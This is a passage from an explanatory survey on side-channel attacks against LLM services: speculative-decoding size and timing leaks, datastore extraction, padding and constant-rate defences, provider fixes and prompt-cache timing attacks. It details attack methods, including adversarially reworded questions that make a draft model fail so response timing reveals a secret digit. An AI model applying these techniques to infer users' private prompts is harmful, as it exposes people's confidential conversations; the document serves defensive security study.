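Providers may replace a speculative decoding scheme quickly. Two weeks after releasing a preview of its V4 models, DeepSeek replaced a scheme that guessed one token per round with the method that Cheng and colleagues describe, which guesses up to five. The change would probably have made a fingerprint based on the old scheme's rhythm useless immediately.

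This decay is mostly an inconvenience for an attacker with an account. Carlini and Nasr needed only 500 requests to train their GPT-3.5 classifier, so an attacker could repeat the training every week. Decay does more to protect old traffic. An internet provider that stored its customers' packets for a year could not train a classifier for them if the server configuration that produced them no longer existed, unless it had collected labelled traces at the time.

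### Counting accepted guesses from message sizes

Wei and colleagues attacked the same mechanism through packet sizes. They imagined a medical chatbot that answers a fixed list of 50 questions and an eavesdropper who wants to know which one a patient asked. The eavesdropper sends each question up to 30 times, records the sizes of the encrypted packets, and trains a random forest on them. They tested the classifier on five new responses to each question.

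They chose four schemes that get their guesses from different places:

- REST looks up the latest words of the response in a datastore of existing text and proposes whatever followed them there. In these tests, the datastore held 120,000 chatbot conversations.
- BiLD uses a smaller model, as in the example about France.
- LADE, short for lookahead decoding, reuses short sequences of tokens that the model has already generated.
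- EAGLE predicts tokens from the main model's own internal calculations.

The table shows how often the eavesdropper was right. A higher temperature makes the model pick its tokens more randomly, so its responses vary more. The last two columns come from harder tests in which the training questions differed from the patient's.

| Scheme | Same questions, temperature 0.3 | Same questions, temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions | Unfamiliar questions |
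|---|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 40% | 36% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% | 25% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% | 19% | 25% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Random guessing | 2% | 2% | 2% | 6% |

At low temperature, the model gives nearly the same answer whenever a question is repeated, so the draft succeeds and fails in nearly the same places. With LADE, two traces of the same question had a cosine similarity of 0.9 or more, while traces of different questions scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Higher temperatures vary the wording and make the pattern less consistent. REST is an exception, which Wei and colleagues attribute to its high and stable rate of correct guesses.

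They also ran a test in which all 50 questions asked for the symptoms of a disease, to see whether the classifier was merely recognising the form of the question. Accuracy remained about as high, and they conclude that the trace leaks the meaning of the conversation. But when ChatGPT rephrased each question without changing its content, accuracy fell to between 19% and 40%. If the trace mainly reflected meaning, rewording should have made little difference. Most of the fingerprint seems to come from the particular wording of an answer, though a smaller part survives when the wording changes.

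In the test with unfamiliar questions, the eavesdropper trained on the symptoms of 50 common diseases without knowing which questions the chatbot could answer. A guess counted as correct if another language model judged that the disease shared symptoms with the right one. An eavesdropper who was right a quarter or a third of the time by this standard would have a hint about a patient's health, but would usually be wrong.

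Packet sizes also reflect token lengths, the leak that Weiss and colleagues had already found. To isolate the effect of speculation, Wei and colleagues repeated the attack with every token padded to the same size, so that only the number of tokens per packet varied. At temperature 0.3, accuracy was still about 80% for BiLD but fell to between 40% and 50% for LADE, so about half of the original success against LADE depended on token lengths. At temperature 1.0, accuracy was roughly 30% for BiLD and 20% for LADE. Speculation therefore leaks information by itself, though less than the headline results suggest.

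### Sizes, timings and a busy server

To compare the two signals, Wei and colleagues ran vLLM, the open-source serving program, with EAGLE on a server more than 1,500 miles from the client. They changed the software to send each token separately, as ChatGPT did. The eavesdropper could then either measure the gaps between packets or add up the sizes of packets that arrived close together to estimate how much text each round had produced.

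| Signal and server load | Temperature 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes, normal load | 77.6% | 65.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Sizes, high load | 77.6% | 65.6% | 44.8% | 24.0% |
| Timing, normal load | 14.4% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Timing, high load | 6.4% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

A busy server should affect sizes less than timing because sizes do not depend on how long a round takes. If the main model accepts three guesses, the round produces four tokens whether it lasts 75 milliseconds or 300. Queues and crowded batches lengthen the gaps between rounds but do not change how many tokens each round produces.

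However, Wei and colleagues only simulated heavy load on the server, by drawing the duration of each round from a statistical distribution that other researchers had fitted to data-centre traffic. The simulation altered only the times, so the first two rows of the table are identical to the last digit. This match follows from the assumption that load does not affect sizes and does not test it. On a real busy network, packets from one round might arrive further apart, or packets from two rounds might arrive together, and the eavesdropper would then add up the wrong packets.

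The assumption also fails for at least one large service. Cheng and colleagues' scheme for DeepSeek-V4 checks fewer tokens per request when the load is higher. With moderate traffic, the main model checks about four to six tokens per request in each round. As more requests arrive, the scheduler drops the guesses least likely to succeed. The number of tokens in a round then depends partly on how many other people are using the service, so message sizes would contain some of the noise that Wei and colleagues found only in timings.

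Heavy load does not necessarily destroy the timing signal either. If every round in the earlier example took 150 milliseconds instead of 75, predictable text would arrive at 32 milliseconds per token and less predictable text at 76, a larger gap than before. Load makes the attack harder when it varies from moment to moment or differs between training and attack. The 2026 paper *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* also treats the benefit of speculation as depending on load, the acceptance rate and the number of guesses.

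The 14.4% is consistent with Carlini and Nasr's near-perfect scores because their test was easier. Their eavesdropper chose between two prompts, one much easier to predict than the other, and had at least 100 training responses for each. Wei and colleagues' eavesdropper chose among 50 medical questions, with 30 responses for each. A score of 14.4% is still about seven times the chance level, so timing leaked some information even in the harder test.

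Wei and colleagues reached 77.6% accuracy on vLLM, using a single server they had set up and modified themselves. Their results above 90% came from research prototypes of the other three schemes. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, incorrectly credits them with over 90% accuracy on production vLLM deployments.

### Speculation in the services of 2026

Speculative decoding has spread since these attacks. Yu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging LLM inference on Google TPUs*, write that it is now the dominant way to speed up language models. Google Cloud's *From research to production* describes serving open models at scale with EAGLE-3, a successor to the scheme that Wei and colleagues tested. In May 2026, Google's *Accelerating Gemma 4* announced free draft models that make the company's Gemma 4 models run up to three times as fast. Anyone who hosts a chatbot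 on one of these models can therefore turn on speculative decoding without building it themselves.

These publications measure speed and do not test what an eavesdropper could learn, but the design of the newer schemes allows a larger leak. DeepSeek's earlier scheme produced one or two tokens per round, so an observer who could count them would learn at most one bit per round. With five guesses, a round can produce one to six tokens, which raises the maximum to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The true figure is lower because some counts are much more common than others. An observer learns nothing from the counts unless the way the service sends its messages exposes the rounds.

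In 2025, *NetEcho* found a similar leak in DeepSeek's own service, identifying the topic of most medical conversations from token counts alone. This is probably the best evidence that this kind of leak has existed in a commercial service, although it came from an earlier model and the older drafting scheme.

### Turning one digit into a delay

Carlini and Nasr's active attacker can add text that creates a recognisable timing pattern in the response, whereas a passive observer depends on the victim's own words to produce one. An attacker who could read the response as well as time it could more simply ask the model to repeat the secret.

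Suppose the prompt contains a secret number, and the attacker adds a yes-or-no question about whether its first digit is 7. The attacker wants a question that the main model answers correctly and the draft model gets wrong. A draft model that is too weak to understand the question might always answer "no". Two things can then happen:

1. The digit is not 7. Both models answer "no", and the main model accepts the guess. The second token comes out of the same round, almost immediately.
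2. The digit is 7. The draft model proposes "no" but the main model rejects it and answers "yes". The server discards the rest of the draft and has to run another round before it can send a second token.

In the earlier example, where each round takes 75 milliseconds, the second token arrives either immediately or 75 milliseconds later. That difference is large enough to distinguish from ordinary network noise in a single measurement.

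A plainly worded question separated the two cases only 56.2% of the time, barely better than chance, because both models could usually answer it. Carlini and Nasr then had GPT-4o reword the question repeatedly, keeping the versions that best separated the two models. After ten rounds, the best version worked 97.2% of the time with a main model of seven billion parameters and a draft model of about two billion. Its phrasing was so awkward that the draft model always answered "no", while the main model could still parse it. With models of 70 billion and seven billion parameters, the success rate was 99.3%. The rewording cost about 20 cents in fees and took less than an hour on one graphics processor.

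Carlini and Nasr write in their abstract that an active attacker can recover personal information such as phone numbers and credit card numbers, but the secrets in their experiment were whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. The reported success rates are for one question about the first digit. Finding a digit with ten possible values takes up to nine such questions. If each answer is correct 97.2% of the time and errors are independent, all nine are correct about 77% of the time. A 16-digit card number could require 144 questions, and all the answers would be correct only about 2% of the time.

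Carlini and Nasr do not expect the questions alone to recover a long secret. They propose using them to narrow the possibilities to a few thousand and then finding the right one by a separate attack that combines many responses. They demonstrated that attack on a set of 1,000 known prompts. The victim's device sends the same secret prompt over and over, each time with a different harmless instruction attached, such as a request for a brief answer or a particular style. Each instruction changes the response and so gives the attacker another look at the secret. If tⱼ is the timing of the response to instruction qⱼ, a natural way to combine the evidence is to choose the prompt p with the highest value of

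Σⱼ log P(tⱼ | p‖qⱼ)

Picking one prompt out of 1,000 requires about 10 bits of information, so 100 responses are enough if each contributes a tenth of a bit. With 100 instructions, the attack identified the right prompt every time on all five methods. When Carlini and Nasr ignored network delays, 20 instructions were enough. Training took 100,000 requests, because the attacker had to send each of the 1,000 candidate prompts with every instruction. Repeating that for every new set of a few thousand candidates would be expensive, and a provider might well notice it.

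### Why gradient search failed

Attackers who have a copy of a model can often find a good question more effectively with gradients than by rewording it through trial and error. Gradients indicate how a small change to the input would change a chosen quantity. Carlini and Nasr tried this with full access to both models, using a known method that builds a string of tokens by repeated substitution.

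Gradients require a quantity that changes smoothly, but response time jumps between two values because a guess is either accepted or rejected. Carlini and Nasr replaced response time with a smooth substitute, the difference between the probabilities that the main model and the draft model give to a distinguishing token such as "yes".

With this stand-in, the search quickly found strings that distinguished a few prompts known in advance, but never one that worked reliably for secret numbers in general. This surprised Carlini and Nasr, because they already knew from the reworded questions that suitable text exists. They blame the search method and suggest that a better stand-in might help. In *Speedbumps*, Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026) have since used a similar search to make a main model reject more guesses on unseen prompts. Their aim was to slow the service down, however, and a string that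 slows every response equally reveals nothing about a secret.

### How realistic the active attack is

The attack requires the victim's device to combine a secret with the attacker's text and send the result many times, while the attacker times the responses without being able to read them. Few applications resemble Carlini and Nasr's example of a research tool that keeps the user's question on the device. An attacker who hid text in a web page would have to make the assistant read the page dozens of times while timing the responses from the network. In an ordinary chat window, the victim would see a stream of odd yes-or-no answers.

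The attack also depends on the server sending the second token as soon as it is generated, and on the draft model failing on the question in the expected way. Carlini and Nasr scored their questions by running both models themselves, which is possible with open models but not with a commercial service whose draft model is secret. They tested the active attacks only on open systems. The passive attacks require much less of the attacker, who needs a place on the network path and an ordinary account for training.

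### Reading a datastore through its accepted guesses

The easiest attack to carry out requires no victim. In Wei and colleagues' attack, a malicious user queries a service that runs REST and watches how many tokens arrive in each round. REST can only guess text that is in its datastore, so when several tokens arrive together, the user knows that the accepted guesses among them appear in the datastore in that order. The user already sees the response, but the side channel also reveals which parts of it match the provider's stored text.

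What the user learns depends on what the model writes. Wei and colleagues compared three ways of prompting it:

| What the user asks for | Unique sequences after 20 minutes | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Random paragraphs | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| Text that uses common English words | 31,000 | 190,000 |
| Text that continues sequences already found | 35,000 | 200,000 |

The last approach was the most productive because a sequence that matches is often part of a longer passage in the datastore.

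The leak is less alarming than these totals suggest. Wei and colleagues report a rate of more than 25 tokens per second, and 200,000 sequences in three hours is about 19 per second. Unless the true token rate was far higher, most of the sequences were only a word or two long. It does a provider little harm if an attacker learns that its datastore contains a common phrase. Rare text, such as a customer's name next to a diagnosis, is more dangerous to leak, but the attacker can confirm it only if the model happens to generate it. The experiment used a public collection of conversations and counted all matches alike, so it does not show how much confidential material an attacker could find.

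The same method can reveal how a provider has configured its system. With LADE, the maximum number of tokens that arrive in one round shows how long the stored sequences are. Wei and colleagues regard such settings as a company's intellectual property.

A user needs only an account to do this, provided that the service streams tokens in a way that keeps the rounds visible. But the attack on stored text works only if the guesses come from a datastore that contains private data. The draft models for Gemma 4, the EAGLE-3 service on Google Cloud and DeepSeek's scheme generate their guesses with a trained network instead of looking them up. A user would learn nothing new from schemes that copy guesses from that user's own prompt.

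In all these designs, rejected guesses stay on the provider's server. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) instead examines a design in which a model on the user's device, with access to private files, drafts tokens and sends them to a larger model in the cloud to check. The researchers planted a six-digit secret code in the private text. The cloud model rejected every draft that contained the code, so the user never saw it, but in 5 of 48 sessions the drafts had already carried all six digits to the cloud provider.

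## Hiding sizes and timing in streamed responses

A provider can defend against a passive attacker by changing the size, timing or number of its messages. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026), a theoretical paper, sorts defences by the signals they change. Padding changes sizes but not timing, while delays change timing but not sizes. Injecting dummy packets, which carry no text, counts as a composite defence because it changes several signals at once.

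| Defence | What it hides | What an observer can still measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed padding | Size of each message | Number and timing of messages | Bandwidth |
| Random padding | Exact size of each message | Approximate total size, number and timing of messages | Less bandwidth than fixed padding |
| Token grouping | Size and delay of each token | Size and timing of each group | Text arrives in jumps |
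| Dummy packets | Which messages carry text | Blurred sizes and timing | Two to three times the traffic |
| Constant-rate sending | Gaps between tokens | Message sizes, unless padded, and the end of the response | Bandwidth or delay |
| Not streaming | Size and delay of each token | Total size and total time | The user waits for the whole response |

### Fixed and random padding

Wei and colleagues tested padding against their own attack, which uses packet sizes to identify which of 50 medical questions a patient asked. For fixed padding, they padded the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, a size that large because some speculative decoding schemes can produce up to 128 tokens in one round. For random padding, they added a random number of bytes to each packet, up to a set maximum. They also tried sending the output of several rounds together. The table shows the attack's accuracy when the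 attacker had trained on the same questions and the model's temperature was 0.8. Random guessing would be correct 2% of the time.

| Defence | LADE | REST | BiLD | Payload compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | 1 |
| Random padding, up to 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
| Random padding, up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1 to 8.2 times |
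| Fixed padding to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 230 times |
| Grouping over 20 rounds | 9.2% | 52% | 11.2% | 1 |

The figure of 230 overstates how much fixed padding would usually increase message size, because it counts only the text in each packet and not the formatting around it. It implies that packets held about 4.5 bytes of text on average. In the earlier example, formatting and encryption added another 117 bytes to every message. If the same were true here, fixed padding would make each message about nine times as large, while random padding of up to 48 bytes would add only about 20%. A scheme that produces at most six tokens per round could also use a much smaller fixed size.

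The padding has to cover the whole message, because padding each token separately would leave the token count visible.

Fixed padding also leaves the number and timing of messages visible, and this test probably did not measure what those reveal. With 50 equally common questions, a classifier that always gives the same answer scores exactly 2%. The scores for REST and BiLD therefore suggest that the classifier could not distinguish the padded traces, even though the responses would have differed in length and a real observer could count the messages.

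Random padding has a further weakness. It hides individual sizes well, but much of the noise cancels out over a long response. Suppose a service sends a response of 400 tokens in 400 messages and adds between 0 and 48 bytes to each, with every whole number equally likely. Then

average total padding = 400 × 24 = 9,600 bytes

standard deviation of the total = √400 × √((49² − 1)/12) ≈ 20 × 14.1 ≈ 283 bytes

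At 4.52 characters per token, the text is about 1,800 bytes long. An observer who knows the padding rule can add up the message sizes, subtract the fixed formatting and 9,600 bytes of expected padding, and estimate the text's length to within about 280 bytes, or 16%. But a single token is only four or five bytes long and its padding varies by about 14 bytes, so the size of its message reveals very little about the token's length.

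The relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of messages, from about 31% for 100 tokens to 8% for 1,600. The observer can also count the messages and divide the estimated length by 400 to get an average of 4.5 bytes per token, accurate to about 0.7. That could be enough to identify some languages. If a language averaged seven bytes per token, 400 tokens would take 2,800 bytes, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the estimate.

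A padding range wide enough to hide the total would more than double the size of the average message, which is about 120 bytes without padding. For the standard deviation of the total to match the 1,800 bytes of text, each message would need up to about 310 bytes of padding.

### Grouping tokens

Sending tokens in groups hides the length of each token and the time between tokens. It can also reduce traffic, because the tokens in a group share one wrapper. Both benefits are only partial if each token keeps its own wrapper inside the group, as Claude's did in 2024.

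Sending tokens in groups delays the text. If a model produces a token every 20 milliseconds and the service sends five at a time, the first token in each group waits 80 milliseconds for the fifth, and the average wait is 40. Few readers would notice. The strongest test by Wei and colleagues grouped tokens over 20 rounds of speculative decoding, which is more noticeable. If a round takes 75 milliseconds, new text appears only every 1.5 seconds. Even with this much grouping, the attack on REST was right about half of the time.

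McDonald and Bar Or simulated token grouping by adding up the sizes and delays of consecutive messages in recorded traffic. They found that grouping five or more tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. For GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers, however, the attack's AUPRC fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, and they could not explain why.

Results were less encouraging for services that already grouped their tokens, such as Claude 3 Haiku and Qwen2.5 Turbo, where scores were still above 90%. One possible reason is that the simulation used groups of a fixed size, while a real service may send whatever tokens are ready. The size of a group can then depend on how quickly the model produced the tokens, and therefore on the text. Grouping tokens by a fixed count would avoid this leak but still reveal the length and timing of each group.

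### Dummy packets

A service can also mix fake messages in with the real ones. The user's software discards the fake ones, but an observer can't easily tell which messages carry text. McDonald and Bar Or prefer this defence to sending at a constant rate because the service can still send real tokens as soon as they are ready. In their simulation, they inserted packets at random intervals, similar in size to the real ones, which typically doubled or tripled total traffic.

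The effect varied widely between models. The table gives the attack's AUPRC when the classifier used only sizes or only times.

| Model and host | Sizes, no defence | Sizes, dummy packets | Times, no defence | Times, dummy packets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini, xAI | 90.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek R1, Microsoft | 87.8% | 70.8% | 63.7% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano, OpenAI | 95.1% | 84.3% | 77.1% | 72.0% |
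| GPT-4o mini, OpenAI | 98.2% | 93.8% | 79.6% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google | 81.0% | 81.7% | 82.2% | 81.7% |

McDonald and Bar Or say that the scores of timing attacks fell by 3 to 8 percentage points, but the scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mistral Large changed by half a point or less. For GPT-4o mini, the score of the attack using both sizes and timing fell from 98.1% to 93.3%.

### Sending at a constant rate

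Sending one message at fixed intervals removes the timing signal more completely. If no token is ready, the server sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and keeps the others for later intervals. The empty messages must be the same size as the real ones, so this defence also needs fixed padding.

Carlini and Nasr used delays they had measured on GPT-4o in 2024 to estimate how much bandwidth and delay sending messages at fixed intervals would add. Sending one every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but increase bandwidth by 50% to 300%. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would increase bandwidth by less than 10% and delay each token by an average of 4 to 13 milliseconds.

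The second option seems to add little delay only because tokens were already arriving at about that pace. Sending one token every 80 milliseconds limits the stream to 12.5 tokens per second. The 200-token response in the earlier example, which the server generates at 20 milliseconds per token, would take about 16 seconds to send instead of 4.5. A provider therefore has to set the rate for each model, and the rate could then reveal which model is answering.

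Speculative decoding makes the choice harder. In the earlier example, predictable text took 16 milliseconds per token and less predictable text took 38. A 16-millisecond clock would preserve the speed-up, but more than half of the messages would be empty during the less predictable text. A slower clock would save bandwidth but lose part of the speed-up. Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a related defence in which the server spreads each round's tokens over the duration of the round, limits how many it sends, and carries any excess over to later rounds.

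Carlini and Nasr write that a constant rate would stop their attacks completely. Those attacks used a fixed amount of each response, such as the first 400 packets, so they did not use its length. In ordinary use, the messages stop when the response ends, so an observer can count them to infer its length. A server could hide the exact length by sending empty messages until the total reaches the next multiple of 100. This would add about 50 messages on average, but the user would not wait for them because the text would already have arrived.

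Some traffic-shaping systems come with a mathematical guarantee. McDonald and Bar Or point to NetShaper, which adjusts packet sizes and timing at regular intervals to provide differential privacy. In its simplest form, this means that for any trace F and any two conversations A and B,

P(F | A) ≤ e^ε × P(F | B)

where a smaller ε gives more protection. The bound applies to every classifier, including ones that nobody has built yet. With ε = 1, a trace could make a topic at most 2.7 times as likely relative to the alternatives. If one conversation in 10,000 concerned a monitored topic, even the most suspicious trace would raise the chance to less than 3 in 10,000.

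### Sending the whole response at once

A service that doesn't stream sends no sequence of small messages for an observer to analyse. According to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the company's API generates the full output and returns it in one response unless the developer asks for streaming. Without streaming, the user has to wait for the whole response, which matters less for background tasks, where nobody reads the text as it arrives.

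Padding also requires fewer bytes. A service could round the 1,800-byte response from the example above up to 4,096 bytes, adding about 2,300 bytes. Random padding over 400 separate messages added 9,600 bytes on average and still let an observer estimate the total length.

The total time, which *Time Will Tell* exploited, remains visible. Hiding it would require delaying short responses until longer ones would have finished.

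In November 2025, Microsoft recommended that concerned users choose non-streaming models and providers that had adopted defences, avoid highly sensitive topics on untrusted networks, and use a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN prevents a café's Wi-Fi operator from seeing which service the user contacts, but it does not necessarily disguise the pattern of the traffic. For example, Alhazbi and colleagues' method of identifying models still worked through a VPN.

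### What providers changed

Cloudflare, a network company that hosts AI models and relays requests to other providers, adopted random padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues told it about their attack. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* describes how the company added a field named "p", containing a string of random length, to each streamed message. Existing software could ignore the field, so customers did not have to change their code. Cloudflare turned the padding on for everyone who used its hosted models or its relay, AI Gateway.

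Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' demonstration but found that accuracy "varied immensely" on other responses and models. It said it had seen no malicious use of the attack.

The relay adds padding even when the original provider does not, but it can protect only the connection between Cloudflare and the customer's application. An observer between Cloudflare and the original provider would still see the sizes of whatever that provider sends.

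A second round of fixes followed the Whisper Leak attack. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November to give them time to respond. OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" that contains random text, Microsoft copied it, and Mistral added a field named "p".

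Other providers declined to act, for various reasons, and several did not respond despite repeated attempts. McDonald and Bar Or do not name them. They write that they notified 28 providers, although the 28 models in their results came from 11 hosts. The seven hosts without an announced fix were Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Groq and Lambda. Some of these already grouped tokens, which McDonald and Bar Or think was probably a design choice rather than a defence.

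OpenAI's API adds padding by default. The reference for the chat interface says the extra characters add a small amount of data as a defence against "certain side-channel attacks", and that developers can disable them to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page whose examples use the 2026 model GPT-6.2 Astra, still lists the setting.

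Under this arrangement, the developer decides whether to keep the padding, although the conversations belong to the application's users. The padding also ends at the developer's server, which may forward the tokens to users without it, as some of the chatbots in *NetEcho* did.

OpenAI's documentation says the field serves to "normalize payload sizes", which could mean making them more uniform rather than just adding random noise. An example in Open Responses, a specification for servers that offer the same kind of interface, has a two-character token with 14 characters of filler in this field, for a total of 16. That would fit a rule that rounds sizes up, but one example can't establish it. If OpenAI does round sizes, the calculation above for independent random padding would not apply directly to its traffic.

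### Disagreement over the remaining risk

To test Microsoft's padding, McDonald and Bar Or collected new live traffic from GPT-4o mini with the padding on and off. Padding lowered the attack's AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Across this test and the simulations of grouping and dummy packets, each defence lowered the score by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points on the GPT-4o mini deployments. McDonald and Bar Or highlighted this model because it was highly exposed and resistant to the defences, so the results probably understate the benefit for other models.

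The paper nevertheless concludes that padded traffic would "likely no longer present a practical risk under current attack techniques", and Microsoft reached the same conclusion about its own fix. The paper also says that no single defence eliminates the leak and that providers may have to keep adapting as attacks improve. The remaining leak is compatible with a low practical risk because a signal can be measurable but too weak to pick out one conversation in 10,000.

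In *NetEcho*, published a month earlier, Zhang and colleagues studied seven kinds of deployment and concluded that existing defences are ineffective in practice. But they did not attack the chatbots that both grouped and padded tokens, and padding worked well for GPT-4o in their simulation. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from studying different traffic. Their results show that grouping alone is often inadequate, which McDonald and Bar Or also found on real services.

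Pouryousef and colleagues argue that hiding only sizes or only timing doesn't stop the main leak, because their classifiers still identified the model about 96% of the time without packet-size statistics. But removing those statistics is different from padding the packets, because the classifiers still had the number of bytes in each burst, which padding would also have changed. Their experiment with teams of agents is closer to a test of padding because it left out every statistic that depended on size. In that experiment, timing and the order of events still revealed the task more than half of the time.

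For ordinary chats, the AUPRC of 92.9% isn't enough to judge whether the remaining risk is practical, because two services with almost the same score can differ greatly in how useful the attack would be for surveillance. In McDonald and Bar Or's main results, the attack scored 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku and 91.0% on Microsoft's version of GPT-4.1 nano. But when the attacker aimed to find 5% of the target conversations, the attack's projected precision was 100% on Claude 3 Haiku and 1.1% on GPT-4.1 nano.

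The score is also hard to compare with the earlier results. In the first round of data collection, the same type of classifier scored 91.3% on Microsoft's unpadded GPT-4o mini, lower than its score on the padded version in the second round. McDonald and Bar Or do not explain the difference. The two collections may have contained different shares of target conversations, which would affect AUPRC.

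McDonald and Bar Or don't report projected precision for padded traffic, although it would be more informative. Showing that padding has made an attack impractical can take much less data than showing that the attack works. For example, if a classifier found 10% of the targets but also wrongly flagged five of 11,716 background conversations, its projected precision would be only about 2%.

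## Probing shared caches for other users' prompts

An attacker who uses the same service as the victim can send prompts and time the responses. If a response starts unusually quickly, the service may have reused computation from another customer's prompt. Padding and token grouping don't prevent this attack, because it doesn't rely on recording the victim's packets. It is possible only where customers share a cache. In autumn 2024, researchers found seven providers that shared caches between unrelated customers.

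### How a stored prefix shortens the wait

A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that begin with the same 500 tokens have the same keys and values for that part. Prefix caching avoids computing them twice, in four steps:

1. The server splits a new prompt into tokens and looks for the longest beginning that it has already processed.
2. It loads the stored keys and values for that part.
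3. It runs prefill only on the remaining tokens, then generates the first token of the response.
4. It stores the keys and values of the new tokens in case another prompt begins the same way.

The match has to start at the first token. Suppose a victim has written "Draft a letter to my landlord about the damp in the bedroom". A later prompt that begins "Draft a letter to my landlord about the rent" can reuse the results for the first eight words, but one that begins "Please draft a letter to my landlord" can reuse nothing. Some newer caches also reuse passages from the middle of a prompt, such as documents that an application has retrieved. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) covers attacks on these caches.

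Song and colleagues estimate how much time a match saves. On an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre graphics processor, a model with seven billion parameters takes about 0.045 milliseconds to process one prompt token, but only 0.35 microseconds to load the token's stored keys and values. With 70 billion parameters, processing takes about 0.45 milliseconds per token. A match of 1,000 tokens therefore saves almost half a second on the larger model, which an attacker can notice in a single measurement. A match of one token is much harder to detect. By the formula given earlier, with one millisecond of noise an attacker needs about five measurements on the larger model and about 500 on the smaller one.

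An attacker whose prompt gets a faster first token than a fresh prompt of similar length can infer that somebody recently sent the same beginning. The lengths have to be similar because short prompts are fast anyway. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *KeyPooling*, a study of companies that resell access to models, that a match only shows that some customer who shares the cache sent the text, not which one.

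Learning that someone has uploaded a known document can still be useful. A law firm that uploads a particular company's accounts may be working on a takeover, and a rival with the same accounts could check whether the firm had uploaded them. Song and colleagues tested this kind of attack on a document summariser they built on DeepSeek's commercial service. DeepSeek keeps the caches of different accounts apart, but all users of the summariser shared the developer's account. The attacker sent 200 documents of roughly 12,000 to 24,000 tokens and correctly identified 89% of those the victim had uploaded, with a false-positive rate of 5%. The attacker needed an exact copy of each document, so it learned nothing about documents it did not already have.

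### Stored answers to similar questions

Semantic caching stores whole answers instead of keys and values. The service turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. "Can I break my lease early?" might match "How do I get out of a rental contract before it ends?", although prefix caching could not match them because they begin with different words.

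A stored answer arrives in milliseconds, while a new one can take seconds, so the attacker can easily tell them apart. A fast reply leaks the meaning of another user's question but not its wording. The attacker also receives the answer the model wrote for that user. This answer is ordinary output, not a side channel, but it could reveal more than the timing does.

Song and colleagues tested GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, with requests to plan a meeting about a named patient's illness. The attacker wanted to know whether anyone had mentioned a particular name together with a particular condition. One probe detected 81.4% of the matching requests, with an average false-positive rate of 4.5%. Five differently worded probes detected 95.4%, with an average false-positive rate of 5.6%.

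Those averages include unrelated requests, which almost never caused a false match. When the victim had asked about the right person but a different illness, the five probes gave a false match 15.2% of the time. At these rates, if an attacker knows that somebody has asked about Alice and considers ten illnesses equally likely, a match for heart disease would be correct only about 41% of the time.

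### Guessing one token at a time

To recover text that it doesn't already have, an attacker has to guess. Suppose a secret has ten tokens and the attacker has narrowed each of them down to 100 candidates. Testing complete prompts could take 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, attempts, which would last about three million years at a million attempts per second. A prefix cache lets the attacker confirm the first token before moving on to the second, so the search takes at most

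10 × 100 = 1,000 probes

With V candidates for each of n tokens, the maximum falls from Vⁿ to V × n.

Attackers reduce the number of guesses further by using their own language model to rank the candidates by how likely they are to come next. The number of guesses a token takes is then its position in the ranking. A predictable word may take one or two guesses, while an unusual surname may take thousands.

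The figure of 1,000 assumes that each probe gives a clear answer and that the target stays in the cache. Real systems make both difficult. For example, many servers match only whole blocks of tokens. *InputSnatch* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports block sizes of 16 tokens in vLLM, 64 at DeepSeek and 128 at OpenAI. If all ten unknown tokens fall within one block, a partly correct guess produces no match, and the attacker again faces 10²⁰ possibilities. An attacker who already knows nine of the ten needs at most 100 guesses.

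Services may also cache only prompts above a minimum length, and Sun and colleagues encountered minimums of 256 and 1,024 tokens. Programming agents make this less of an obstacle because they put long, publicly known instructions before each user's request. In the 17 sets of instructions that Sun and colleagues examined, an attacker could reproduce the first 1,559 to 8,794 tokens exactly.

The server may also delete the target prompt from the cache before the attacker recovers it. Servers discard old entries when memory runs out or after a set time, which in 2024 ranged from about five minutes at Anthropic to hours or days at DeepSeek. At 5,000 requests per minute, OpenAI's limit for some customers, an attacker could make 25,000 probes in five minutes. Each probe also takes up cache memory, so the attacker's own guesses can push out the target prompt.

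*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the time difference between cache hits and misses was easiest to see with long matches, large models, slower graphics processors and few other users. The difference was negligible on a model with half a billion parameters. Under heavy load, queueing delays hid it on every model tested.

Small error rates add up because the attacker tests many wrong candidates for each right one. If 1% of wrong candidates look like matches, an attacker who tests 50 of them for a token has about a 40% chance of at least one false match. Once the attacker accepts a wrong token, no later guess that builds on it can match.

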